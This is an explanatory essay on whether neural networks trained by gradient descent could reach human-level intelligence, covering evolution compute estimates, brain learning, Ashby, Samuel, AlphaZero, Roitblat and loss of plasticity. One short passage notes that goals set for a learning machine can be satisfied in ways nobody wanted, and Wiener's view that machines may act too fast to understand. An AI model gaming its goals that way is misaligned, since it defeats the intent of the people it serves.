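Even if evolution was not especially lucky, simulating it would take an enormous amount of computing. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the total at about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put the largest AI training runs of 2025 at roughly 5 × 10²⁶, so the simulation would need about 200 trillion times as much computing.

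Such estimates count the computing that animal brains have done. Shulman and Bostrom start with 10¹⁹ insects, give each 100,000 neurons, and multiply by ten to include other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. If one operation per second is enough to stand in for a neuron, the total is 3 × 10⁴¹, close to Cotra's figure. With the most detailed neuron models, it would be about ten billion times higher. (Their paper's published lower bound is about a thousand times smaller than these inputs imply.)

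A figure like this includes brains but not the bodies and surroundings in which they develop, which evolution did not have to simulate. It treats Earth's history as typical, although a planet where intelligence evolved may have been lucky. It also assumes that engineers would repeat the whole process without shortcuts, so it is much more useful as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

Engineers simulating evolution could take many shortcuts. Most natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, and much of it went into contests between parasites and immune systems. It also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Engineers could test directly for reasoning, set gradually harder problems, and change the method when progress stalls. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether such shortcuts would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. It would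 have to fall by about 14 to match the training runs of 2025. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the reduction will be large enough for simulated evolution to succeed, and nothing in the evolutionary record shows that it will be.

### A learner, not a finished mind

Engineers don't train language models by simulating evolution, and Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks they are unlikely to build AGI in any similar way. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argues against a scenario in which an automated search does the real design work and finds an inner algorithm that people barely understand, and this algorithm is then an AGI on its own, without further search.

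Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, as they have designed nearly all others so far. The Wright brothers, similarly, studied soaring birds but designed their aircraft themselves. Learning algorithms are well suited to human design because they rest on fairly simple principles and are slow to run. If each trial of a new learner takes months, an automated search gets only a few dozen bits of information before its designers lose patience. Even if a search did find a good learner inside a network, the network might run it very inefficiently, like a computer that sorts a list by multiplying matrices.

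Byrnes prefers to compare evolution to engineers, the genome to the source code they write, learning during a person's life to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. On this view, an AGI would probably keep learning while it works, as people do. He concedes that a search might instead produce a system that starts with broad knowledge and can extend it without further training, but he considers this unlikely. He didn't expect successors of GPT-3, an early large language model, to become AGI, and if they did, he expected continued training to be the reason.

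The size of the genome supports his analogy. Human DNA has about three billion bases, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one bit for each synapse would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. So the genome can't contain a list of synaptic strengths, and evolution must have produced a way to grow a brain that learns most of what an adult knows.

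A genome can still give a baby reflexes, drives and a tendency to notice faces without listing any connections, because a short rule can describe a huge regular pattern. Byrnes added a correction to his post for this reason, noting that 100 trillion synapses in a perfect grid would store no information. In a discussion titled *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he contrasts his view with a school that considers learning less important, in which he places the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. But even that school needs learning to explain how people come to know French or chemistry.

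People also inherit knowledge through culture. Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in other species, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information forward. Early humans had to build a culture from almost nothing, while engineers can train a network on the writing that culture has produced.

Byrnes's objections therefore weaken the comparison between gradient descent and evolution, but they leave a comparison with childhood that supports the claim better. Selection effects can hide any amount of luck in the origin of the human genome. But given the right starting point, learning to think like a person is reliable. Nearly every child who inherits that genome learns a language, and selection effects can't explain this, because observers would exist even if many children failed to.

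Childhood also involves much less computation than evolution. The table below compares 20 years of one human brain, taken to have 10¹¹ neurons, with a billion years of all animal brains, using Shulman and Bostrom's figures for the computation required by different models of a neuron.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per second | One brain for 20 years | All brains for a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
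| Most abstract | 1 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Simple | 1,000 | 6 × 10²² | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 8 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Most detailed | 12 billion | 8 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The largest training runs of 2025 already used more computing than it would take to simulate a childhood with any brain model except the most detailed. But nobody could run the simulation, because nobody knows the brain's initial wiring or its learning rules well enough. Evolution took so much computation because it had to find these, and the table doesn't estimate how hard it would be for people to find a substitute.

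### Whether the brain uses gradient descent

The comparison with childhood would be closer if brains learned by gradient descent. When a pianist hits a wrong note, some synapses need to change, and the brain has to determine which ones and in what direction. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it in artificial networks, but in its standard form it sends errors backward through the same weights that carried signals forward. Synapses mostly work in one direction, so a brain using this method would need return paths whose strengths match those of the forward connections. According to MIT, neuroscientists also doubted that living cells could deliver a signal tailored to each neuron.

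Recent experiments have weakened this last doubt. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained mice to control a device with their brain activity. It is normally almost impossible to know what one neuron contributes to a behaviour, so the experimenters defined the contributions themselves by choosing two intermingled groups of four or five cortical neurons and setting how each group's activity affected the reward. They then looked for teaching signals in the dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive input.

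In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, Francioni and colleagues report signals that differed from neuron to neuron. Each signal's sign depended on the neuron's role in the task, and the signal predicted how that neuron's activity would change as the mouse learned. Disturbing these signals with light impaired learning. This is good evidence that a brain can send individual neurons information about how to change, and that it uses this information to learn.

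The experiment does not show that the mice used backpropagation. Some forms of reinforcement learning also give each neuron its own signal, as does target propagation, in which each layer receives a target for its activity instead of an error. The task also involved fewer than a dozen chosen neurons, while backpropagation in a large network has to assign credit through many layers. The *Nature* paper says that how the brain solves credit assignment "remains unknown". *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (2026) studied mice learning to aim their tongues at a water spout and found that activity in the outermost dendrites distinctly encoded corrective movements, but it describes the nature of any credit calculation there as unclear.

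Models show that brain-like circuits could assign credit without copying backpropagation exactly. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025), each artificial neuron has a separate dendrite, which computes an error as the difference between excitation from higher layers and inhibition from its neighbours. The network uses only this local information to assign credit across several layers. The University of Bern (2026) announced a mechanism for matching return connections to forward ones. Random fluctuations in the neurons' activity reveal where connections are asymmetric, and distant synapses can then adjust to each other without communicating directly. Experiments have yet to show whether brains use these mechanisms.

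Some learning in the brain looks quite different from gradual error correction. According to a textbook rule, neurons that fire together wire together. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a mechanism that works over longer timescales than this rule and can change the brain after one event. Gradient descent usually takes small steps over many examples, so a brain that depends heavily on changes from single events may learn in a way that standard training doesn't imitate.

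In October 2026, researchers at MIT reported a neural network that develops its own way of learning. Michalowski (2026) explains in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* that the network's units start with random connections and follow simple instructions about how and when to change them. Dvořák writes on a Czech news site that the network learned to classify images about as well as conventionally trained networks. If brains organise themselves this way, evolution may not have needed to specify a complete learning procedure.

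Children seem to need far less data than language models, which is perhaps the best reason to suspect that the brain has a better learning method. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern considers several explanations, including richer senses, bodies, and the freedom to choose what to learn, and finds none satisfactory. But he also notes that nobody has found a biologically plausible rule that outperforms backpropagation, and that in many narrow comparisons networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people or animals. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than we do. Gwern's speculative proposal is to use gradient descent differently, by training much larger networks with bigger steps on small, varied datasets.

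If the brain turns out not to use anything like gradient descent, we would know that the brain's method can produce general intelligence but not whether gradient descent can. That would be a reason for less confidence in gradient descent, but it wouldn't establish a barrier, just as birds' lack of propellers doesn't show that propellers can't keep an aeroplane in the air. To establish one, a sceptic would have to identify an ability that the brain's learning rule provides and show that no training by gradient descent could provide it.

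A difference between the brain's learning rule and gradient descent can't by itself rule out every gradient-trained network. Abbe and Sandon's universality theorem implies that specially wired networks trained by gradient descent could match the brain's rule wherever that rule learns efficiently from random examples. The theorem doesn't cover everything a child does, because children choose their own experiences.

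### What is left of the four barriers

If the brain's physics is computable, which Penrose denies, then the existence of human beings shows that neural networks can represent general intelligence. A brain is a finite physical system, so some program can reproduce what it does, and neural networks can run any program.

The evidence against the search barrier is less complete. Evolution shows that a blind search by small improvements can reach general intelligence, but gradient descent in particular might still get stuck, for example because some essential ability provides no useful gradient until all its parts are in place. Natural selection can make larger jumps and redesign the learner, so it might escape where gradient descent would get stuck, and its success may also have been luck.

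Children show that a couple of decades of human experience provide enough training signal for a learner with a suitable inductive bias to develop general intelligence. The genome's contribution to that bias fits in less than a gigabyte, although it needs a living cell to read it. A sceptic can still argue that text and simulations lack something essential that a child gets from the world, or that engineers can't give a network the right bias. But the sceptic can't plausibly argue that no obtainable signal is enough for any learner, because people get a sufficient one by growing up.

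These existence proofs affect the compute barrier least. Simulating evolution would take far more compute than is available unless shortcuts reduce the amount by many orders of magnitude. Simulating a childhood might be feasible, but only for someone who already had the right learner. Finding a network and a training signal that work would take an amount of compute somewhere between the two, and we can't determine that amount from evolution or the brain.

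## The objection that a designer must be smarter than what it designs

Natural selection has no intelligence, so if it produced human beings, a product can be more intelligent than whatever produced it. Some people accept this and still doubt that human beings could deliberately build a machine more intelligent than themselves. They argue that the makers have to supply everything in the machine, and that nobody can supply what they don't have. René Descartes used a similar principle in 1641, that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, to argue that God exists.

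Read literally, the objection leaves room for AGI, because a machine that can do what people do only has to match its designers. A stronger form, that a machine can do only what its designers understood well enough to put into it, does threaten AGI. This form is false as it stands, because neural networks have recognised faces for years even though no engineer can write down how to do it. But several writers have defended versions that need a longer answer.

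### From Lovelace to Chiang

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. He thought the objection rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every instruction in a program without knowing what the program will do.

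François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made an empirical version of this objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own, so a single brain evidently can't. The essay opposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects intelligence to grow as civilisation and AI advance, but only at a linear pace.

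By 1900 billions of people had lived and none had flown an aeroplane, so a record like this is weak evidence about what comes next. Chollet also allowed that civilisation as a whole may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than one person's. Engineers who train networks draw on their civilisation's mathematics, chip factories and libraries, so his argument doesn't apply to them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains what individuals achieve. But he disagrees about the pace of progress, because scientific advances help people make further ones. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers.

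The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in *The New Yorker* in 2021. De Vries recounts in *Until Its Time Comes* that Chiang believes recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation, not of individuals. The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* reports that he likens the intelligence explosion to the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from a definition. He also asks how far anyone can optimise a system for every possible situation, including ones it has never met. That is a good question about unlimited intelligence, but AGI needs only the human range, which people reached without being optimal for every situation. Chollet and Chiang could therefore both be right about runaway self-improvement even if gradient descent produced an AGI.

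### Ashby and Bigelow

In March 1952, at one of the Macy conferences on feedback and control, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He wanted to exclude machines that win by calculating further ahead, so if the designer could see only three moves ahead, the machine was also limited to three. To win, the machine would have to judge positions better than its designer could teach it to.

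Ashby thought a chess machine could outplay its designer. In his proposal, the machine randomly varies how it judges positions, plays many games, and keeps the variations that win. The designer doesn't have to judge which variations are good, so the designer's judgement doesn't limit the machine's.

Julian Bigelow, who had been chief engineer of John von Neumann's computer project at Princeton, answered that randomness adds no information, since a table of random numbers contains nothing about chess. The machine would do just as well on average by working through a systematic list of variations, so whatever it learns can't come from the random source.

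Both men were right. Bigelow had ruled out one source of the knowledge, but Ashby's machine had another, the results of its games. In a paper on the same question that year, Ashby argued that a machine can come to show more design than its designer put in if it can use information from its own experience. The editorial introduction to a later reprint, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, concludes that such a machine has two designers, the person who built it and the environment that sends it information.

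### Twenty bits

Suppose a chess strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to castle early and whether to prefer bishops to knights. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strategies. One is the best, and the designer has no idea which. Identifying it takes at least 20 bits of information, because one bit can at best halve the number of candidates.

A random number generator can propose any of the strategies, but its proposals don't depend on which one is best. Its first proposal has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being right, the same as a guess by the designer, so it contributes no bits, as Bigelow said.

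A game that ends in a win or a loss gives at most one bit of information, and only if both results were equally likely beforehand. So the machine needs at least 20 games to get 20 bits, however cleverly it chooses what to try. In practice it needs many more. If the choice being tested raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 60%, each game gives about 0.007 bits, so 20 bits take about 2,700 games.

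The designer supplies a procedure for varying strategies, playing them, and keeping the ones that win. This procedure would be the same whichever of the million strategies was best, so it can't already contain the best strategy. The information about which one is best comes from the world, which here means the rules of chess and the opponents.

A machine that learns chess by playing against copies of itself has no outside opponents to learn from, and its designer supplied the rules. Those rules already determine the best move in every position, so the machine learns nothing its designer didn't supply, but only in the sense that anyone who knows Euclid's axioms already has all of his theorems. Turing's reply to Lovelace applies here, because the designer knows the rules but not their consequences. A machine can therefore get ahead of its designer by observing or working out things the designer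 hasn't.

### Ashby's intelligence-amplifier

Ashby developed the idea in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He compared the designer objection to a claim medieval engineers might have made about levers and pulleys, that no machine can put out more work than a man puts in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal. Energy is conserved at every stage, but the small amount the stoker uses to lift the coal releases the much larger amount stored in it.

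Ashby thought that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from the possible ones. Generating candidates is easy, since a child doodling symbols would eventually write down every equation, so he looked for a way to amplify selection. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. A designer can similarly select a goal from a few alternatives and leave the machine to select a way of reaching it from billions.

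Ashby had already built a small example, the Homeostat. It had four electrical boxes that acted on one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles left their central positions, the machine changed its own connections until they came back. He had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without knowing which would work. Picking one of them is a selection of about 18 bits.

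He also considered the objection that such a search would take too long. If an answer has 1,000 components with 100 possibilities each, trying every combination takes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. If the machine can test each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one per second. In the example with 20 choices, testing each choice separately takes 40 trials instead of a million. Real problems fall between these extremes, and Ashby couldn't say where. He offered two reasons for hope, that the parts of real systems are often partly independent and that small changes in them usually have small effects. The theorems about staircases and parities described earlier make the same distinction precise for gradient descent.

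Ashby's method requires something that can recognise a solution when one appears, a requirement he passed over quickly. This was trivial for the needles, and in chess the rules determine who has won. But he also hoped to apply the method to social problems, with goals like fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and those goals are much easier to satisfy in ways nobody wanted.

### Von Neumann's threshold

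Von Neumann examined a related worry in the late 1940s. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete plan of the product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan. The product should then be simpler than its builder, and successive machines would get simpler with each generation.

Von Neumann answered this objection by describing a machine with three parts. A constructor builds whatever machine a coded description specifies. A copier duplicates descriptions. A controller runs the constructor and the copier, then places the copied description inside the new machine. If the description specifies these three parts, the machine reproduces itself. If it also specifies an extra device, the offspring has everything its parent has plus that device. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines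 above it can build more complex ones.

This removes a supposed logical obstacle, but complexity is different from intelligence. A machine can be more complicated than its parent and no better at anything. The construction also doesn't explain where a useful description of D would come from. If it comes from random changes to the description, something has to select the changes that help, and Ashby proposed using the results of games to do this.

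### Conservation of information

The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design in biology, defends the most technical version of the objection. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, measure what a search owes to prior knowledge. If p is the probability that a blind search succeeds and q the probability that an assisted one does, the assistance is worth

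log₂(q/p) bits

They call this quantity active information. Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. It has 100,000 combinations, so eight different tries have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Someone who knows that every digit is even has only 3,125 combinations to try, so the same number of tries has an 8 in 3,125 chance, which is 32 times as high. The hint therefore provides five bits of active information, one for each wheel.

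Repeated guessing helps very little by this measure. As long as success remains unlikely, Q blind tries are worth about log₂ Q bits. Doubling the number of tries therefore adds only about one bit, and 1,024 tries are worth about ten. Dembski and Marks conclude that no search algorithm creates information, based on such calculations and the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern an average over all possible problems. They say that when an algorithm does well on a hard problem, the information came from the programmer.

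One might answer that the programmer found a good algorithm by searching for one. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) ask where a successful search gets its assistance and argue that finding a good search is at least as hard as the original problem. Dembski still defends the principle, which appears in the show notes to ID The Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) as the claim that a search redistributes information from existing sources.

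The arithmetic is correct and is consistent with Bigelow's point about randomness, but it doesn't show that the existing source has to be the programmer. Dembski and Marks mention another way to open a safe, by listening to its tumblers. A safe-cracker who does this learns the combination from the safe. Whoever trained the safe-cracker had to know that tumblers make a noise, but didn't need to know any of the digits. Similarly, the designers of gradient descent assume that small changes to the weights will produce small, measurable changes in the error, and the training data supply the rest of the information.

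Anyone who replies that this assumption is itself a lucky find is relying on a baseline in which all possibilities are equally likely. Dembski and Marks count as assistance whatever makes a search do better than it would under that baseline. The mathematician Olle Häggström attacked this premise when Dembski used it against evolution, and concluded in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005) that the argument was irrelevant to biology. If every assignment of fitness to genomes were equally likely, a genome that differed from a working one by a single letter would be no more likely to work than a genome picked at random. Real organisms survive most single mutations, so fitness isn't assigned that way. Häggström later answered Dembski and Marks with a reply whose title, as reported in The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007), states that a uniform distribution is a model assumption.

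Dembski could respond that the orderliness of nature itself needs an explanation. Perhaps it does, but engineers can use it without explaining it. A network trained in an orderly world can draw on that order whatever its source, and the result doesn't depend on how intelligent the engineers are.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM tested this in practice with a program that learned checkers. The program scored a position using a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces each side had and how freely they could move. It then looked a few moves ahead, and if the score there differed from the score for the current position, it adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. The method was a forerunner of today's reinforcement learning.

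Samuel reported in 1959 that his checkers program learned to play better than he could in 8 to 10 hours of play. He had given it the rules, a goal and an incomplete list of features, but hadn't told it how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad. The program eventually reached the level of a good county player, far above his own.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew on such programs to argue that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them dangerous. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. A machine might also act so fast that people understand its strategy only after it has finished the task.

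Samuel disagreed, although his own program was Wiener's best evidence. In a reply in *Science* a few months later, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel was mainly concerned with goals, while Wiener was also talking about skill. Samuel's program did pursue the goal he had given it, but its skill is evidence against him, because he didn't know the right weights and so couldn't have put them in. His statement is true of the program's instructions but not of the ability that resulted, unless "put in" covers every consequence of the instructions, including those the programmer could not have foreseen.

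Wiener also noted that the program was limited to the factors people had given it, though it could change how much weight it gave each one. He saw no definite level at which machines would have to stop as they moved from playing to improving their policy to higher levels of planning. But he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time, even if that level kept rising.

### Better players than their teachers

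In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess, but no human games and no list of factors or other advice about what makes a position good. A network with random starting weights proposed moves and estimated who would win, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. Gradient descent then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games.

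AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips and played about 44 million games against itself. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero therefore won by judging positions better, much as Ashby had wanted, although it still calculated far more than any person can. A later DeepMind network played fast chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead, but it learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions instead of teaching itself.

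AlphaZero had no human teachers, but language models learn largely from human writing, so their critics often suspect that they can't become better than the people they imitate. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024) by training transformers to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a certain level. The training data recorded the moves as text, and the models received no reward for winning.

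The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500 against weakened versions of Stockfish. In the usual rating systems, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the points. The models outplayed the people they had learned from only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable move. At the normal temperature of 1, they played about as well as those people.

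For example, suppose that 40% of weak players find the good move in some position, and the rest divide equally among six mistakes, at 10% each. A perfect imitator finds the good move 40% of the time. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Temperature | Probability of the good move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 98% |

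The model acts like a majority vote of the players. Each player blunders in some positions, but the positions and the blunders differ from player to player, so the blunders are outvoted. The method backfires if most players share a mistake. If half of them made the same wrong move, a model at low temperature would make it nearly every time. According to Zhang and colleagues, a third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them because their errors were less varied.

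This result refutes the claim that an imitator can never outperform the people it imitates, but it doesn't show that an imitator can far outperform them. A rating of 1,500 is ordinary for a regular player, and a majority vote can't select a move that hardly anyone makes.

### What Brahe's records contained

A machine can also learn something by imitation that none of the people it imitates knew, if their records contain it. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets, and after his death in 1601 Johannes Kepler used the measurements to discover that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never knew. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a hypothetical AI that has read only texts from before Brahe's death and has to predict each entry in his journal. Because Brahe wrote down where Mars was, the AI would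 need to know when Mars would appear to stop and move backward across the sky to predict the entries well, while Brahe could only wait and observe it.

Brahe's observations were accurate enough for Kepler to reject one of his own models, in which Mars moved on a circle. The model differed from some of the observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, and Kepler trusted them to within about 2 arcminutes. With a squared penalty, an error of 8 arcminutes adds 16 times as much to the loss as an error of 2. A network that had learned only the circular model would therefore still have a clear gradient to follow toward a better one, even if nobody alive knew what the better model was.

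Gradient descent on planetary records need not lead to Kepler's laws, because many formulas fit the same records. A network might learn a patchwork of corrections that predicts Mars well in the years it was trained on but fails on a new comet. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The example shows that a learner is limited by what human records contain, which can be more than the people who made them understood. It doesn't show that training will extract this additional information. If the records contain no trace of something, no amount of training on them will reveal it, and the learner has to make its own observations.

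### What people still supply

People chose chess or checkers for these programs to learn, built the learners and defined success as winning. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and argues that it keeps current and foreseeable generative models from becoming AGI. He lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the measures of progress, the choice of problems and the prompt, and only one machine contribution, the adjustment of weights by gradient descent. In his comparison, a runner who drives almost to the end of a marathon and walks across the line deserves no credit for running it.

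The list is useful, but its length proves little. One entry may be a single number, such as the context size, while the machine's only entry covers everything training stores in the weights. For AlphaZero, that included everything it knew about chess beyond the rules. DeepMind used the same general design for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so the design can't have contained the strategy for any of the three games.

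The list also combines help in building a system with help in using it. Before or during training, people choose the layers, the training data and the rule for changing the weights. An AGI could get all of this from its makers and still be able to do what people do, just as a child gets its brain from a genome and its education from other people. But people may also have to write prompts and select problems every time they use the system. If a system always needs a person to turn a vague difficulty into a well-defined task, it lacks an ability that most jobs require.

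Roitblat makes a serious point in distinguishing well-structured problems, which have a definite test for success and a fixed set of moves, from ill-structured ones, which somebody has to frame before anyone can solve them. Solving E = mc² for a given mass takes high school algebra, while arriving at the equation took a new way of thinking about mass and energy. He complains that developers often turn a hard framing problem into an easy classification problem, then credit the model with solving the original.

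Roitblat illustrates the missing ability with a puzzle about a chessboard that has two diagonally opposite corners removed. The solver must work out whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. A solver who doesn't think of the colours could try arrangements for a very long time without getting any closer to a proof. Roitblat says that current models can repeat such insights from the web but couldn't solve an insight problem whose answer nobody had written down.

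That would be a search barrier if it held for every gradient-trained network, but training can provide partial credit even when one puzzle doesn't. A network that practises on many puzzles can get credit for habits that often help, such as counting what a move leaves unchanged, and can then use them on a new puzzle without further gradient descent. If Anyone Builds It notes that AI systems have shown signs of doing novel mathematical work since early 2025, though it did not consider these skills general enough to match the best human researchers at their most visionary.

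Roitblat's best argument is that the work people do for AI systems is part of the range of human problem solving. Someone invented backpropagation, and a system that covers the whole range should be able to make inventions of that kind. He is right if AGI means the range of humanity as a whole, but he asks too much by the more common standard of a well-educated adult, since hardly anyone could have invented backpropagation. He says AGI may be achievable but will take inventions that nobody can predict, and he gives no reason why those inventions couldn't be new networks or training signals for gradient descent.

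Researchers could test the surviving objection by removing human help in steps. They could first let an automated search choose the network's design, then let the system choose its own training examples, and finally give it only a vague aim and have it propose its own measure of success. AI systems already do part of this work at the companies that build them. The objection would gain support if performance collapsed whenever people stopped making one particular decision, and further training on that kind of decision did not help.

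A direct test would give systems and people the same poorly defined problem, for example that a town's water supply keeps failing and nobody agrees why. Judges who didn't know which answers came from machines could assess how well each framed the problem, and later results would show which plans worked. Roitblat warns that a correct answer doesn't reveal how the solver reached it, because the solver may have memorised it. That is true of a single published test, but memorisation is a much less plausible explanation for success on hundreds of new problems with different structures. Roitblat also accepts that careful experiments could distinguish general ability from shortcuts. If a gradient-trained network repeatedly found worthwhile problems, set sensible standards and met them without a person restructuring the task, that would refute the claim that such networks can only finish what people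 have begun.

Engineers might also directly train the ability to ask good questions. People often recognise a good question they could not have thought of themselves, so their judgements could serve as a training signal. Even when experts can't tell in advance which framing of a problem is best, they can still check afterwards whether a plan based on one of them worked, for example by testing the water supply it was meant to improve.

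## Controlled experiments on suspected limits of gradient training

Researchers have run experiments on four suspected limits of gradient training besides dependence on human help: networks may lose the ability to learn, fail to recombine what they know, lack the data they would need, or make too many small errors to finish long tasks.

### Networks that stop learning

A person can learn Portuguese at 40, but most networks learn nothing after their release because engineers freeze the weights first. To add a lot of new data, engineers usually discard the network and train another on the old and new data together. Continuing gradient descent on the existing network would be much cheaper if it worked.

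Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard forms of gradient training often can't keep learning new tasks. They paired up the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 small pictures and was tested on 200 others. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant the network had become worse at learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers.

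This is different from forgetting, because nobody tested the network on old pairs. It can also happen when the task stays the same. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt.

In these networks, many units had stopped responding or had become copies of one another. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that gradient descent can't undo either condition. A unit stuck where its slope is zero never changes, like the one in the toy network that started at w = −1. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights compute the same thing and have the same slopes, so they stay identical after every step.

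This does block the search, but a small disturbance can be enough to escape it. In small networks, adding noise 1% as large as the gradient for a single step was enough to start separating the copies. Vision transformers, which process images, also escaped after a small disturbance but made little progress afterward.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training:

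1. Keep a running score for each unit, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Occasionally pick the unit with the lowest score, ignoring units that are too new to judge.
3. Give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the network's answers don't suddenly change.

In one experiment, this method replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, while gradient descent still adjusted all the weights at every update. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn through thousands of tasks.

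Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that sustained learning needs a random component. But ordinary training already has one, because it starts from random weights, and continual backpropagation only repeats this randomization a little at a time. The resulting network is still gradient-trained in the sense used here. Dohare and colleagues also write that the problem "is not intrinsic to deep learning".

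Its results also cast doubt on whether the random component is always necessary. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, and gradient descent reduces the total. This adds no extra randomness, yet the network's learning kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It worked less well for the walking robot, because the weights in the robot's network became too small for it to settle on good behaviour.

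In *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Lillo and Cheney (2025) changed only the units' activation function. A "leaky" unit passes on a fraction of a negative sum where a standard unit outputs zero, so the leaky unit's slope is never zero. Leaky units raised average accuracy on the series of ImageNet tasks from 73.7% to 85.3%, and raised accuracy from 26% to 98% in a test that kept assigning new random labels to the same pictures. Both kinds of unit did equally well when a network could train on all its data at once, which may be why few people had noticed the difference.

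These tests may exaggerate how much networks lose their ability to learn. Liu and Mou (2026) point out in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that most of the tests switch tasks abruptly, whereas the meanings of words, for example, shift slowly. When they blended each task into the next, networks lost much less of that ability.

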